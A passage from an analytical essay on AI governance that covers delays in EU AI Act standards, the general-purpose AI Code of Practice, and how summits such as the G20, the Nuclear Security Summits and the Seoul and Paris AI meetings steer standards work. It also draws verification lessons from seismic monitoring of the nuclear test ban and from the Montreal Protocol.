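The first standard to get through the whole procedure is thus a management-system standard, and it sets no limit on how often an AI system may fail. The cybersecurity draft is more ambitious. According to its summary in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, it will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a safeguard adequately addresses a given vulnerability. Its publication is planned for 12 January 2027, so at least this draft will miss the end-of-year target. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027. If the drafts are delayed by another two months, the Commission will probably have to extend the request or issue a third one.

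The political timetable for JTC 21 was never realistic. Under the original deadline, the committee had less than two years, with only nine months left after the final text of the AI Act appeared. EN 18286 was adopted about 38 months after the first request. An ISO or IEC project with an extension could take longer, even though those committees don't usually have to work from a law that is still changing.

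### Why the high-risk duties moved

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that ranks job applicants, now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. AI built into products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

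The official explanation is that late standards delayed the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The version that the European Union published adds that keeping the August date would have created costs that the date did not justify. The Commission had originally proposed that the duties start six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

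A more sceptical reading is that many people wanted a delay anyway and the late standards gave them a respectable reason. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies had publicly asked for a two-year pause. The Omnibus also contains plenty of relief unrelated to the missing standards, such as a softer duty to train staff in AI and simpler registration for some systems. And the Act lets companies show that they meet its requirements without using standards, while the Commission could have written its own "common specifications" as a fallback but had not.

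Parliament and the Council rejected the Commission's link to the availability of standards and chose fixed dates. These were the latest dates that the Commission's proposal would have allowed, and they are close to what the link would probably have produced. The Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If the cybersecurity standard appears in January 2027, is the last one needed and takes as long, the Commission will cite it in April. Under the link, the rules would then have applied six months later, in October 2027, about seven weeks before the new deadline. Rejecting the link is therefore only weak evidence for the sceptical reading, that legislators cared about more than standards. Fixed dates also prevent a slow committee, or a company that benefits from its delays, from postponing the law again just by missing another target.

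The late standards therefore explain the length of the delay quite well, but not why there had to be one. The EU could have applied the duties in August 2026 and accepted higher costs and some inconsistent enforcement, or written common specifications in time. It judged those options worse than 16 months without the duties, and the pressure to cut burdens on business probably made that judgement easier. If the standards had been ready in 2025, supporters of a delay would have lost their best argument, though they could still have argued that the national authorities were late.

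### The Code of Practice as a stand-in

The ten areas cover high-risk systems. A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, including frontier models, and the EU has a Code of Practice for that part. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter leaves companies considerable discretion over how much risk is acceptable.

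Until a harmonised standard exists, the Act lets developers rely on the Code to show that they meet their legal obligations. A developer that declines to sign, as Meta did, has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting those obligations.

The Code has less legal effect than a cited standard. The Omnibus states that codes of practice do not give a presumption of conformity, and the European Commission describes that presumption as unique to harmonised standards. A signatory can present its adherence as evidence of compliance, but it can't require the Commission to presume compliance. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve such codes by a formal legal act, on the grounds that their effect was too limited to need one.

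The Code may stand in for a standard for a long time. The Commission's current request to CEN and CENELEC covers only high-risk systems, not a standard to succeed the Code. If the Commission asked for one in early 2027 and the work took as long as EN 18286, the standard would arrive in 2030. By then, the models that worry governments most would have spent five years under the EU's weaker kind of legal reference. One advantage is that experts can revise a code faster than a standards committee can revise a standard. Roberts and Ziosi argue for a similar division of labour, in which traditional standards bodies handle well-established problems and faster-moving institutions handle new ones.

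### Private committees and public law

CEN and CENELEC are private associations. The experts on their committees are unelected, and many work for companies that the standards will affect. The public normally has to buy the standards to read them. Critics object that such bodies should not write texts that work as law. This objection is especially strong for AI, because AI standards have to address discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights as well as technical faults.

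Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened the critics' case. The first, *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), arose after floors and ceilings cracked in a Dublin youth centre. The builder blamed the crushed stone under the floors, which was supposed to meet a harmonised standard. The Court held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it, so the Court can interpret it. It gave weight to the Commission's role in requesting the standard, monitoring the work and publishing the reference. But it also held that the presumption of conformity did not bind the Irish courts in a contract dispute between two companies.

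Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused, citing copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), the Court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, because people need to be able to read the law that applies to them. The ruling didn't abolish copyright in standards. In its 2025 request for AI standards, the Commission acknowledged the judgment and accepted that people may ask for access to these standards too.

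Harmonised standards are legally voluntary, as defenders of the system often reply, but this is a weak defence because the presumption of conformity makes every other route riskier, and a small company may not be able to afford the alternative. A better defence is that public authorities keep control both before and after a standard is written. The Commission decides what to ask for and can refuse to cite the result, governments and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard, and since *James Elliott* the Court can interpret one. Critics would also have to name a better author for the standards. Parliament lacks the expertise, and common specifications would move the work to Commission officials, who are also unelected.

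Defenders can also point to who takes part. The consumer organisation ANEC helped to write EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness. However, taking part does not guarantee a vote, and the emergency measures of October 2025 narrowed participation in the drafting by giving six drafts to a small group. Those drafts still go back to the working groups and out to public enquiry, but the law firm CMS reports that critics, including some of the committee's own drafters, think the shortcut weakens consensus and could do serious harm. The pressure to keep the law on schedule thus made it harder to defend the standards as the work of everyone concerned.

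The Commission has been reluctant to accept responsibility for the process. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, raised the transparency of JTC 21 and its mix of experts. The Commission had told the complainant that it was not responsible for the process or its outcome, which the Ombudsman found hard to reconcile with recent case law. The Commission sent a detailed reply in February 2026. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman then acknowledged that several points were clearer but saw important issues remaining.

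The Commission is more involved than that denial suggests. Its FAQ states that officials attend meetings but do not draft. Hennessy and Mügge found that officials had taken an active part in working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights, and that the EU admits this was exceptional. In their view, the EU wants to delegate the detailed work, but the work is too political to let go of, and too much interference could damage the integrity of European standardisation. The critics' usual remedy, more public control, would make the standards more accountable but harder to present as the independent judgement of experts, which is one of the main reasons for delegating the work.

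## What summits can do for standards work

Heads of government can ask ISO to write a standard and offer money, but they can't order it to, because its committees answer to national standards bodies. The European Commission has far more leverage over CEN and CENELEC than any summit has over ISO, yet CEN and CENELEC missed two of its deadlines for AI standards.

Political scientists call this kind of indirect steering orchestration. In *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015), Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl describe it as a chain of three parties. An orchestrator, such as an international organisation or a group of governments, enlists an intermediary that shares its aims. The intermediary then tries to influence the targets, the people whose behaviour the orchestrator wants to change. The intermediary takes part voluntarily, and the orchestrator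 can offer it ideas, money and standing but can't command it.

Governments that pass a law govern their targets directly and with binding force. Abbott and his co-authors call it delegation when governments hand the job to an agency whose powers they can withdraw, and collaboration when they agree voluntary promises directly with the targets. By these definitions, much of what happens at AI summits is collaboration rather than orchestration, because ministers deal directly with AI companies and leave out the standards bodies.

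A summit can steer standards work in roughly five ways, none of which makes a standard legally binding. Leaders can give a particular body a mandate to do the work, set a deadline so that the body puts it ahead of other projects, and fund experts who couldn't otherwise attend. They can also press for wider membership, so that the countries expected to follow a standard have a say in it, and arrange a public review that shows who has followed it.

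### Bank capital after the 2008 crisis

The G20, a group of the world's largest economies, used all five after the financial crisis. At their first summit, in Washington in November 2008, G20 leaders called for emerging economies to join the Financial Stability Forum, a small group of finance ministries, central banks and regulators that the G7 had set up in 1999. In London in April 2009, they turned the Forum into the Financial Stability Board (FSB), with a stronger mandate and every G20 country as a member. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international standards for bank capital, grew from 13 jurisdictions to 27 that year. The Bank for International Settlements, which the world's central banks own, hosts and supports both bodies.

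In Pittsburgh in September 2009, G20 leaders asked for new capital rules by the end of 2010. The Basel Committee's governing body agreed on the main numbers in September 2010, the G20 endorsed the package in Seoul in November, and the committee published the text of Basel III in December, about 15 months after Pittsburgh. Basel II, the previous version, had taken five years from the first consultation paper to the final text.

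Basel III is a performance standard that sets a numerical minimum for bank capital. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses, and the rules measure it against the bank's assets, weighted by risk. Basel III raised the minimum for the best-quality capital from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 4.5%, and added a 2.5% buffer that a bank can use in bad times if it limits its dividends. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets thus needs €7 billion of this capital instead of €2 billion. The Basel Committee also tightened the definition of what counts.

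The committee met the deadline partly by leaving the hardest questions for later. It softened a rule on easily sold assets in January 2013 and postponed its full application from 2015 to 2019. It took until December 2017 to settle the most contested question, which was how far banks could use their own models to calculate the risk of their assets. Under the compromise, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of the figure given by the standard method. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's own models give €60 billion, the bank must use at least €72.5 billion.

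Since 2012, teams of supervisors from other countries have compared each member's rules with the Basel text and published a grade on a four-step scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant". By the end of 2016 they had graded the capital rules of every member. Most were compliant, often because the country had corrected its rules during the review. The United States got "largely compliant" in December 2014. The European Union was the only member with an overall grade as low as "materially non-compliant". Nobody could penalise it, and it kept one of the main exemptions the reviewers had criticised, which spares banks from holding capital against certain risks on derivatives they sell to non-financial companies. The grades cover only the written rules, so a country can score well and still supervise its banks badly.

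Governments were slower with the 2017 package. The committee moved the start date from January 2022 to 2023 because of the pandemic. The EU applied most of the package in January 2025 but postponed the part on trading risks, and British regulators put most of it off until January 2027. American regulators proposed a version in July 2023, which banks fiercely opposed, and still had no final rule two years later. The committee and the review procedure were the same, but the crisis was a decade old and leaders had other worries. The 2017 rules were also more contested than the earlier ones, which would have slowed them at any time.

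The financial crisis led to both the summits and Basel III, and regulators who had just seen banks collapse would have raised capital requirements even without the summits. The summits probably helped by speeding up the work and by securing seats for China, India, Brazil and others, which made it easier to present the result as a world standard.

The Basel Committee was also unusually easy to steer, because its members are the central banks and regulators of the countries whose leaders meet at the G20. Accounting is a fairer test of orchestration because its standard-setters are private boards. At the same Pittsburgh summit, the G20 called for a single set of global accounting standards and asked the international and American boards to finish aligning their rules by June 2011. The boards missed that deadline. They agreed on a standard for revenue in 2014 but adopted different rules on when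 a bank must book losses on its loans, and the United States never switched to the international standards.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

President Barack Obama convened the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in April 2010 to make it harder for terrorists to steal highly enriched uranium or plutonium. More summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. The number of countries taking part rose from 47 to 53.

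The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had already published detailed guidance on guarding nuclear material, so the summits didn't have to commission a standard. But the guidance was voluntary, and some governments wanted to keep it that way. At the 2014 summit in The Hague, the three countries that had hosted summits (the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands) therefore offered an optional joint statement, which 35 of the 53 countries signed. They committed to meet the intent of the IAEA's recommendations in their national rules, assess their own arrangements, invite foreign experts for periodic peer reviews and act on the findings. Later that year, the IAEA circulated the statement as an official document, INFCIRC/869, which any member state could join. China and India joined in 2016, but Russia and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons, did not.

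The phrase "meet the intent" lets a government keep a rule that differs from the guidance in its details but does the same job, so more governments probably signed than would have under stricter wording. It also makes a breach hard to prove. The peer reviews don't help much, since the country under review decides whether anyone else may read the report.

An outside organisation, the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, filled some of the gap. Since 2012 it has published an index in which it scores countries on nuclear security and counts those that hold at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material. There were 32 in the 2012 edition, 25 in 2014, 24 in 2016, and 22 in 2018, 2020 and 2023.

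The summits may not explain the fall and the flat line after it, because the easiest cases went first and most of the countries that remained had weapons or research programmes they did not want to give up. The timing of individual pledges is better evidence of the summits' influence. Ukraine promised at the 2010 summit to give up all its highly enriched uranium by the next one, and the last shipment left in March 2012, days before leaders met in Seoul. But shipping uranium away has little to do with standards. The IAEA guidance is about protecting the material that stayed, and on this the index found much slower progress by 2020 than in the summit years, and worsening conditions in many places by 2023. Relations with Russia had collapsed in the meantime and the pandemic had disrupted inspections, so the end of the summits is only one possible reason.

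The most durable results were those that governments moved into permanent institutions. States can still join INFCIRC/869 through the IAEA. A 2005 amendment strengthening the treaty on protecting nuclear material needed about a hundred ratifications, and it entered into force in May 2016, five weeks after the last summit. The amended treaty has its own review conference, which first met in 2022. No permanent institution took over the practice of leaders meeting every two years with something to announce, and that practice ended with the summits.

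### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout development, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay below them, and say whether outsiders, such as governments, take part in the assessment. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, which was easy to check.

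METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. All 12 were among the 20 signatories. xAI's framework was still marked as a draft.

The pledge achieved less than the compliance rate suggests, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit. Of the 17 signatories that hadn't, nine (53%) had one by March 2025. Most of the nine published in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. The deadline very likely caused at least the timing, since it is hard to think of another reason for companies as different as Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42 to publish the same kind of document in the same few weeks.

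Nobody had written a standard for such a framework, so each company decided how to define a dangerous capability, how to test for it and how much detail to give. This makes the 12 frameworks hard to rank, although a reader can check that they exist. The commitments also didn't provide for an official review. METR and other outside groups did the counting, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative had done for uranium, and a company that published nothing lost little besides goodwill.

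### The Hiroshima code and the OECD's questionnaire

The G7 has come closest to orchestration in the strict sense. In October 2023, it published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had launched that year as the group's chair. In the tenth of the code's 11 actions, the G7 asks developers to help write international technical standards and adopt them where appropriate. It made this request to companies and gave no mandate to any standards body.

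The G7 turned to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body with mostly rich member countries and a large research staff, for the follow-up. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework, a seven-part questionnaire on topics such as risk assessment, security and incident management. Developers fill it in voluntarily and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations had responded in time for the OECD's first analysis later that year.

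The G7 is thus the orchestrator, the OECD is the intermediary and the developers are the targets. The OECD gave the code a permanent office, which the Seoul commitments lacked, that asks all developers the same questions and invites updates. But it doesn't verify the answers. A developer can report that it runs red-team exercises, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, without showing that the exercises are any good. Supervisors from other countries would not accept a similarly unsupported claim from a bank.

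Japan still treats the process as the main forum. In November 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called the process a common foundation for AI governance and said she would urge other countries to use it effectively, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). She also wants to host an AI summit in Japan soon.

### What the Paris Call commits anyone to

She was speaking at the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. President Emmanuel Macron chaired it on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people attended in person or by video, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI and representatives of the United Nations and the OECD. ABC Color describes the meeting as continuing talks between leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June.

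The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Élysée and other signatories, has three parts. In the first, policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is to focus on misuse, particularly in cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. Under the second part, on responsibility, developers are to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to set up ways to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. Governments accept that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage. The third part covers early warnings of serious incidents and protected channels for whistleblowers.

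In the first part, the signatories write that the framework "would be supported by common technical standards, evaluation tools and methodologies" that keep up with the models, but they do not ask anyone to write these standards. They mention only one body in connection with the work, the international network of government AI evaluators, and merely "recognize the role" that it and similar networks can play in making test results comparable.

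The second part has a stronger sentence on standards, which may matter more. The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation by third parties. This resembles legal reference to standards, but in a political text. Its force depends on what the authorities have recognised. In the EU, to which three of the signatory states belong, there is no harmonised standard for frontier models, only the Code of Practice, and the Call doesn't specify whether a code counts as a standard. A company that operates mainly where no authority has recognised a standard has committed to very little. But a country that later adopts a demanding standard could hold the signatories to it without reopening the Call.

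Other parts of the Call are loosely worded. Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already restricts outside testers could read these qualifiers as permission to continue. The most concrete promise is to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standardised format and to set up a public repository for material such as benchmarks and test protocols. That format would itself be a small technical standard, but the Call does not assign anyone to design it. The signatories will also explore whether a mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help.

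The Call sets no date for the framework, the format or the repository, and it has no provision for checking whether the signatories have done what they promised.

### Who signed, and who stayed away

Official lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society groups, including LawZero, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and leaves out one company, Sakana AI of Japan.

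The Canadian list is probably right about the states, at least for the day of the meeting. The nine states on the Dutch list are the host and the eight countries whose leaders attended, according to the French presidency's account in ABC Color, so whoever compiled the list may have confused attendees with signatories. Japan did not join. Its chief cabinet secretary said the next day that the government was still considering its response and should not prejudge any particular approach, ASCII.jp reports. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* nevertheless lists Japan as an endorser.

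The texts also differ. The French and Dutch versions include verification among the areas where the signatories want quick results, but the Canadian version omits the word. The discrepancy is small and may only be a late edit that one office overlooked, but verification is the item on that list that governments find hardest to agree on. An institution with a secretariat would keep one authoritative text and one list of signatories.

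The missing signatories matter more than the confusion. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting but did not sign. Only five of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments are among the Paris Call's ten signatories: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Amazon, Nvidia and xAI did not sign either. The other five signatories include Synthesia, which makes video avatars, and Hugging Face, best known for hosting other people's models. Mistral AI signed both texts, although it was not on METR's list of companies with a published framework in March 2025.

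CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, complained that the Call lacks a means of enforcement, and Stanciuc adds that it sets no shared risk limits. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the statement but that it would never work without regulators and people to follow it up. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says it isn't clear who will enforce the commitments or how much they can achieve without the two countries that lead in AI.

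Critics are right that summit commitments lack penalties, but agreements without penalties can still have an effect. INFCIRC/869 has none, and neither does Basel III at the international level, yet both changed what some governments did. Both had a written standard to refer to, and Basel III also had someone whose job was to check compliance. Martin-Bariteau's criticism that follow-up is missing is therefore more serious than the objection about penalties.

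The Call's supporters can reply that it is only weeks old and still open to new signatories, and that first declarations are usually vague. But the G20 leaders' first declaration, made in Washington in 2008, was not especially vague. They attached an action plan listing tasks due by 31 March 2009, four and a half months later, and named bodies to carry out many of them.

### The AI summits against the older cases

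| Means | Bank capital | Nuclear security | Seoul commitments | Hiroshima code | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Basel Committee to write capital rules | States to follow existing IAEA guidance | Each company to write its own framework | OECD to collect reports | None |
| Deadline | End of 2010 | In practice, the next summit | February 2025 | Regular reporting rounds | None |
| Money | Central banks' own bank supports the secretariats | Pledges to the IAEA's nuclear security fund | None | OECD staff run the framework | None |
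| Membership | From 13 to 27 jurisdictions | From 47 to 53 states, 35 of which signed the 2014 statement | From 16 to 20 companies | G7, with outside supporters | Six states and ten companies at first |
| Public review | Published grades from foreign supervisors | Peer reviews, often confidential, and an outside index | Outside counts only | Published answers, unverified | None, though signatories promise a repository |

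AI standards work probably suffers most from the absence of a mandate. In finance, the G20 could turn to a committee that had written two earlier versions of the same standard, and in nuclear security the guidance already existed. For frontier models, there is no agreed text to endorse and no single body that everyone would expect to write one. Once such guidance exists, the 2014 nuclear statement would be an attractive model, because a few willing governments could commit to meeting the guidance's intent without waiting for Washington or Beijing.

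Deadlines have a more mixed record. They worked best when whoever made the promise could keep it without anyone else's agreement, as Ukraine could with its uranium and Meta with its safety framework. When several parties had to agree first, the results were worse. The Basel Committee met its deadline by postponing the most contested rules, while the accounting boards and the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act missed theirs. If the Paris signatories had asked ISO and IEC for a standard within 15 months, the time Basel III took, the normal ballots and comment period would have taken about 32 of the 65 weeks, leaving about 33 for everything else. A summit that wants a full standard quickly would have to request one on an easier part of the subject, such as the format for reporting test results.

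Nobody seems to have offered money for common AI testing standards at any of these meetings, though AI summits do sometimes create or fund other things. The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* from Paris in February 2025, which the Prime Minister's Office of Canada released, announces a public-interest AI platform and incubator, and welcomes an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. The organisers of that summit built institutions for the subjects they cared about most, which did not include safety testing. Paying for the travel and working time of experts from small organisations would be a cheap way to help.

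Widening membership has made it harder to be precise. The New Delhi Declaration has 88 endorsers and commits none of them to test a model, while the Paris Call is more specific and has six states. A vague text can still lose signatories. When the United Kingdom declined to sign the statement of February 2025, a government spokesman complained it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) suggests that staying close to Washington was probably the stronger motive, and notes that China did sign. By November 2026, China had not joined the more specific Paris Call. The G20 added members and kept its numerical requirements for bank capital, but its members had all just been through the same crisis and no large country gained from leaving its banks short of capital, whereas governments that see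 AI as a race have more to lose from a common rule.

Public review is the method that the AI summits have neglected most and could copy most easily. The Basel grades led many countries to fix discrepancies before publication, but the EU was large enough to ignore the grades. Something similar would probably happen in AI, where published grades might influence a mid-sized developer that needs customers' trust but have less effect on the biggest firms or on the American and Chinese governments. However, foreign supervisors could grade banking rules only because they had a common text to grade them against, whereas reviewers of the Seoul frameworks had 12 different documents and no agreed criteria.

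In September 2026, 20 countries signed a statement urging United Nations members to explore an international body able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds. Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, reports that one of the signatories, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney, had also spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. FSB members already supervise banks at home and can write what they agree into their own rules, but few countries have an authority with comparable powers over frontier AI developers. Members of a new board might therefore lack the powers to implement its standards for the first few years.

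The United Kingdom wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the end of November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, put human control of AI at the centre of the presidency. *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a proposed "Manchester Compact" on human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. A one-year presidency is long enough to name a body, set a date and agree who will check the results, but too short to finish a standard.

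The G20 would include both the United States and China, which the Paris Call did not. But it decides by consensus, so the United States could block an agreement. In 2009 the United States was among the governments pushing hardest for banks to hold more capital. Its position on AI is different. On the day the 20 countries issued their statement, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

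## How technical work makes a political agreement possible or holds it up

Governments are reluctant to limit their own weapons or industries if they can't tell whether their rivals are keeping to the same limit. Political leaders therefore sometimes have to wait for technical experts to work out how to check compliance and to agree that the method is sound.

Inspectors don't need to catch every breach to deter cheating. Suppose a government would gain 20 by cheating unnoticed and lose 30 if others caught it. If p is the chance of getting caught, the government would gain on average from cheating only if 20(1 − p) > 30p, which means p is below 40%. But all the parties need to have roughly the same estimate of p, and they won't if each uses its own instruments and interprets the readings in its own way.

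In the foreword to NORSAR's *Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (1993), the Norwegian foreign ministry called effective verification "of utmost importance" in any arms control agreement, but governments sometimes join agreements without it. More than 180 states have joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a large secret weapons programme. States will evidently accept limits they can't check if they think they are giving up little. Shared measurement matters most when keeping a limit means giving up a lot and a cheating rival would gain an advantage.

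### Seismologists and the nuclear test ban

On 19 September 1957, the United States carried out RAINIER, the first underground nuclear test to leak no radioactive material. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tonnes of TNT. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, announced that no instruments more than 400 km away had detected the test. Console (2025) recounts in *The GSE Story* that scientists protested and the Commission raised the figure to 3,700 km because of a recording from Alaska. That figure was also doubtful, because the recording contained many other signals of similar size that day. The Commission wanted to keep testing, and a short detection range would have made a test ban look impossible to police.

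In July 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva. They agreed that instruments could readily detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere and the ocean. Seismic waves were the only signal from a deep underground test, and earthquakes produce those too. The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 control posts with about ten seismometers each. These would identify 90% of the earthquakes that were as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, and inspectors would have to investigate the other 10%. The Soviets estimated 20 such cases a year and the Americans 100, so they were implicitly assuming annual totals of 200 and 1,000 earthquakes.

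Seismologists could narrow that gap by counting earthquakes, but they couldn't settle how many foreign inspectors a secretive state should admit. By early 1963, the Soviet Union was offering two or three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. That summer the two countries and the United Kingdom banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The ban's scope matched what experts had agreed they could detect. It also matched public fears of radioactive fallout from tests above ground, so detection may not have been the main reason for leaving underground tests out.

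Experts continued to meet occasionally. After one such meeting in July 1973, two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that only a permanent group with a clear mandate would produce results. On 22 July 1976, the Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE). It asked the group to specify a monitoring system, including its stations, communications and data centres, but not to negotiate a treaty or say whether there should be one.

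Analysts need readings from several stations to locate a seismic event, because they work from differences in when its waves arrive. To tell whether it was an explosion or an earthquake, they then estimate its depth and compare different types of wave. An event 50 km down can't be a bomb, and explosions tend to produce weaker surface waves than earthquakes of similar size. To make readings from different countries comparable, the group agreed on what each station would report. The basic report gave the arrival time, size and frequency of each signal, and was short enough to send by telex over the world's weather network. For suspicious events, other countries could ask for the full recording.

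The group then ran three global trials, mostly with natural earthquakes, so countries could practise without discussing anyone's bombs.

| Trial | Date | What countries exchanged | Where analysts processed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1 | 1984 | Basic reports | Experimental centres in several countries |
| GSETT-2 | 1991 | Basic reports and full recordings | Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
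| GSETT-3 | January 1995 to February 2000 | Real-time data, later from other kinds of sensor as well | One prototype centre in Arlington |

In a 1974 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviets of probable breaches, based partly on seismic magnitudes that the two sides interpreted differently. A typical formula for estimating yield from magnitude is m = a + 0.75 log₁₀Y, where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and a depends on the rock. The rock under Nevada absorbs more energy than the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so an analyst who used Nevada's a would overestimate Soviet yields. If a is 0.35 too low, the estimate is too high by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, and a legal test of 150 kilotons appears to be about 440 kilotons.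 In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's site, and both ratified the treaty in 1990.

Talks on a complete ban began in January 1994, and the mandate quoted by the Acronym Institute required negotiators to take the GSE's work into account. In January 1996, while the talks were still under way, a speaker at a monitoring conference presented lessons from the third trial in a paper published as NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996). The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty that September.

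VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) credits the GSE with keeping the idea of a ban alive when there was "little or no political appetite" for one. It also calls the group the only ongoing multilateral dialogue on disarmament during the Cold War. This is an exaggeration because the same Geneva conference spent the 1980s negotiating on chemical weapons. VERTIC, a non-profit specialising in verification, was exploring a similar group for nuclear disarmament when it published the paper, and Console had been a member of the GSE, so neither is a neutral judge of the group.

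The GSE ran a global trial in 1984, but a test ban followed only 12 years later, after the Cold War had ended and the main nuclear powers had begun to stop testing. The experts didn't create that political opportunity, but their work let the negotiators start from a tested design. The diplomats also didn't wait for the technical work to be finished, and the third trial continued for more than three years after they completed the treaty.

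Seismologists can estimate the chance of detecting a small nuclear test, but the test's military value is outside their field. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, and no network can detect them all, especially if a country muffles the blast in a large cavity. Suppose the network has a 30% chance of detecting each small test. The chance of detecting at least one in a series of five is then 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Supporters of the treaty can argue that a country needs a whole series to develop a new weapon, and opponents can argue that even one or two tests would be useful.

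Three decades after its adoption, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it first. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, partly over verification and partly over whether American warheads would remain reliable without tests. China signed but never ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India had objected that the treaty let the nuclear powers keep their weapons, a problem that better monitoring could not solve. The monitoring network does work, and it detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* describes the body in Vienna that builds the network and promotes ratification.

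### A solvent in the military specifications

The negotiators of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, avoided much of the measurement problem by choosing a quantity that was easy to count. They limited each country's production and "consumption" of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 30 has consumed 90, even if some of it is still in a warehouse. Officials could check this with factory and customs records instead of inspecting millions of refrigerators.

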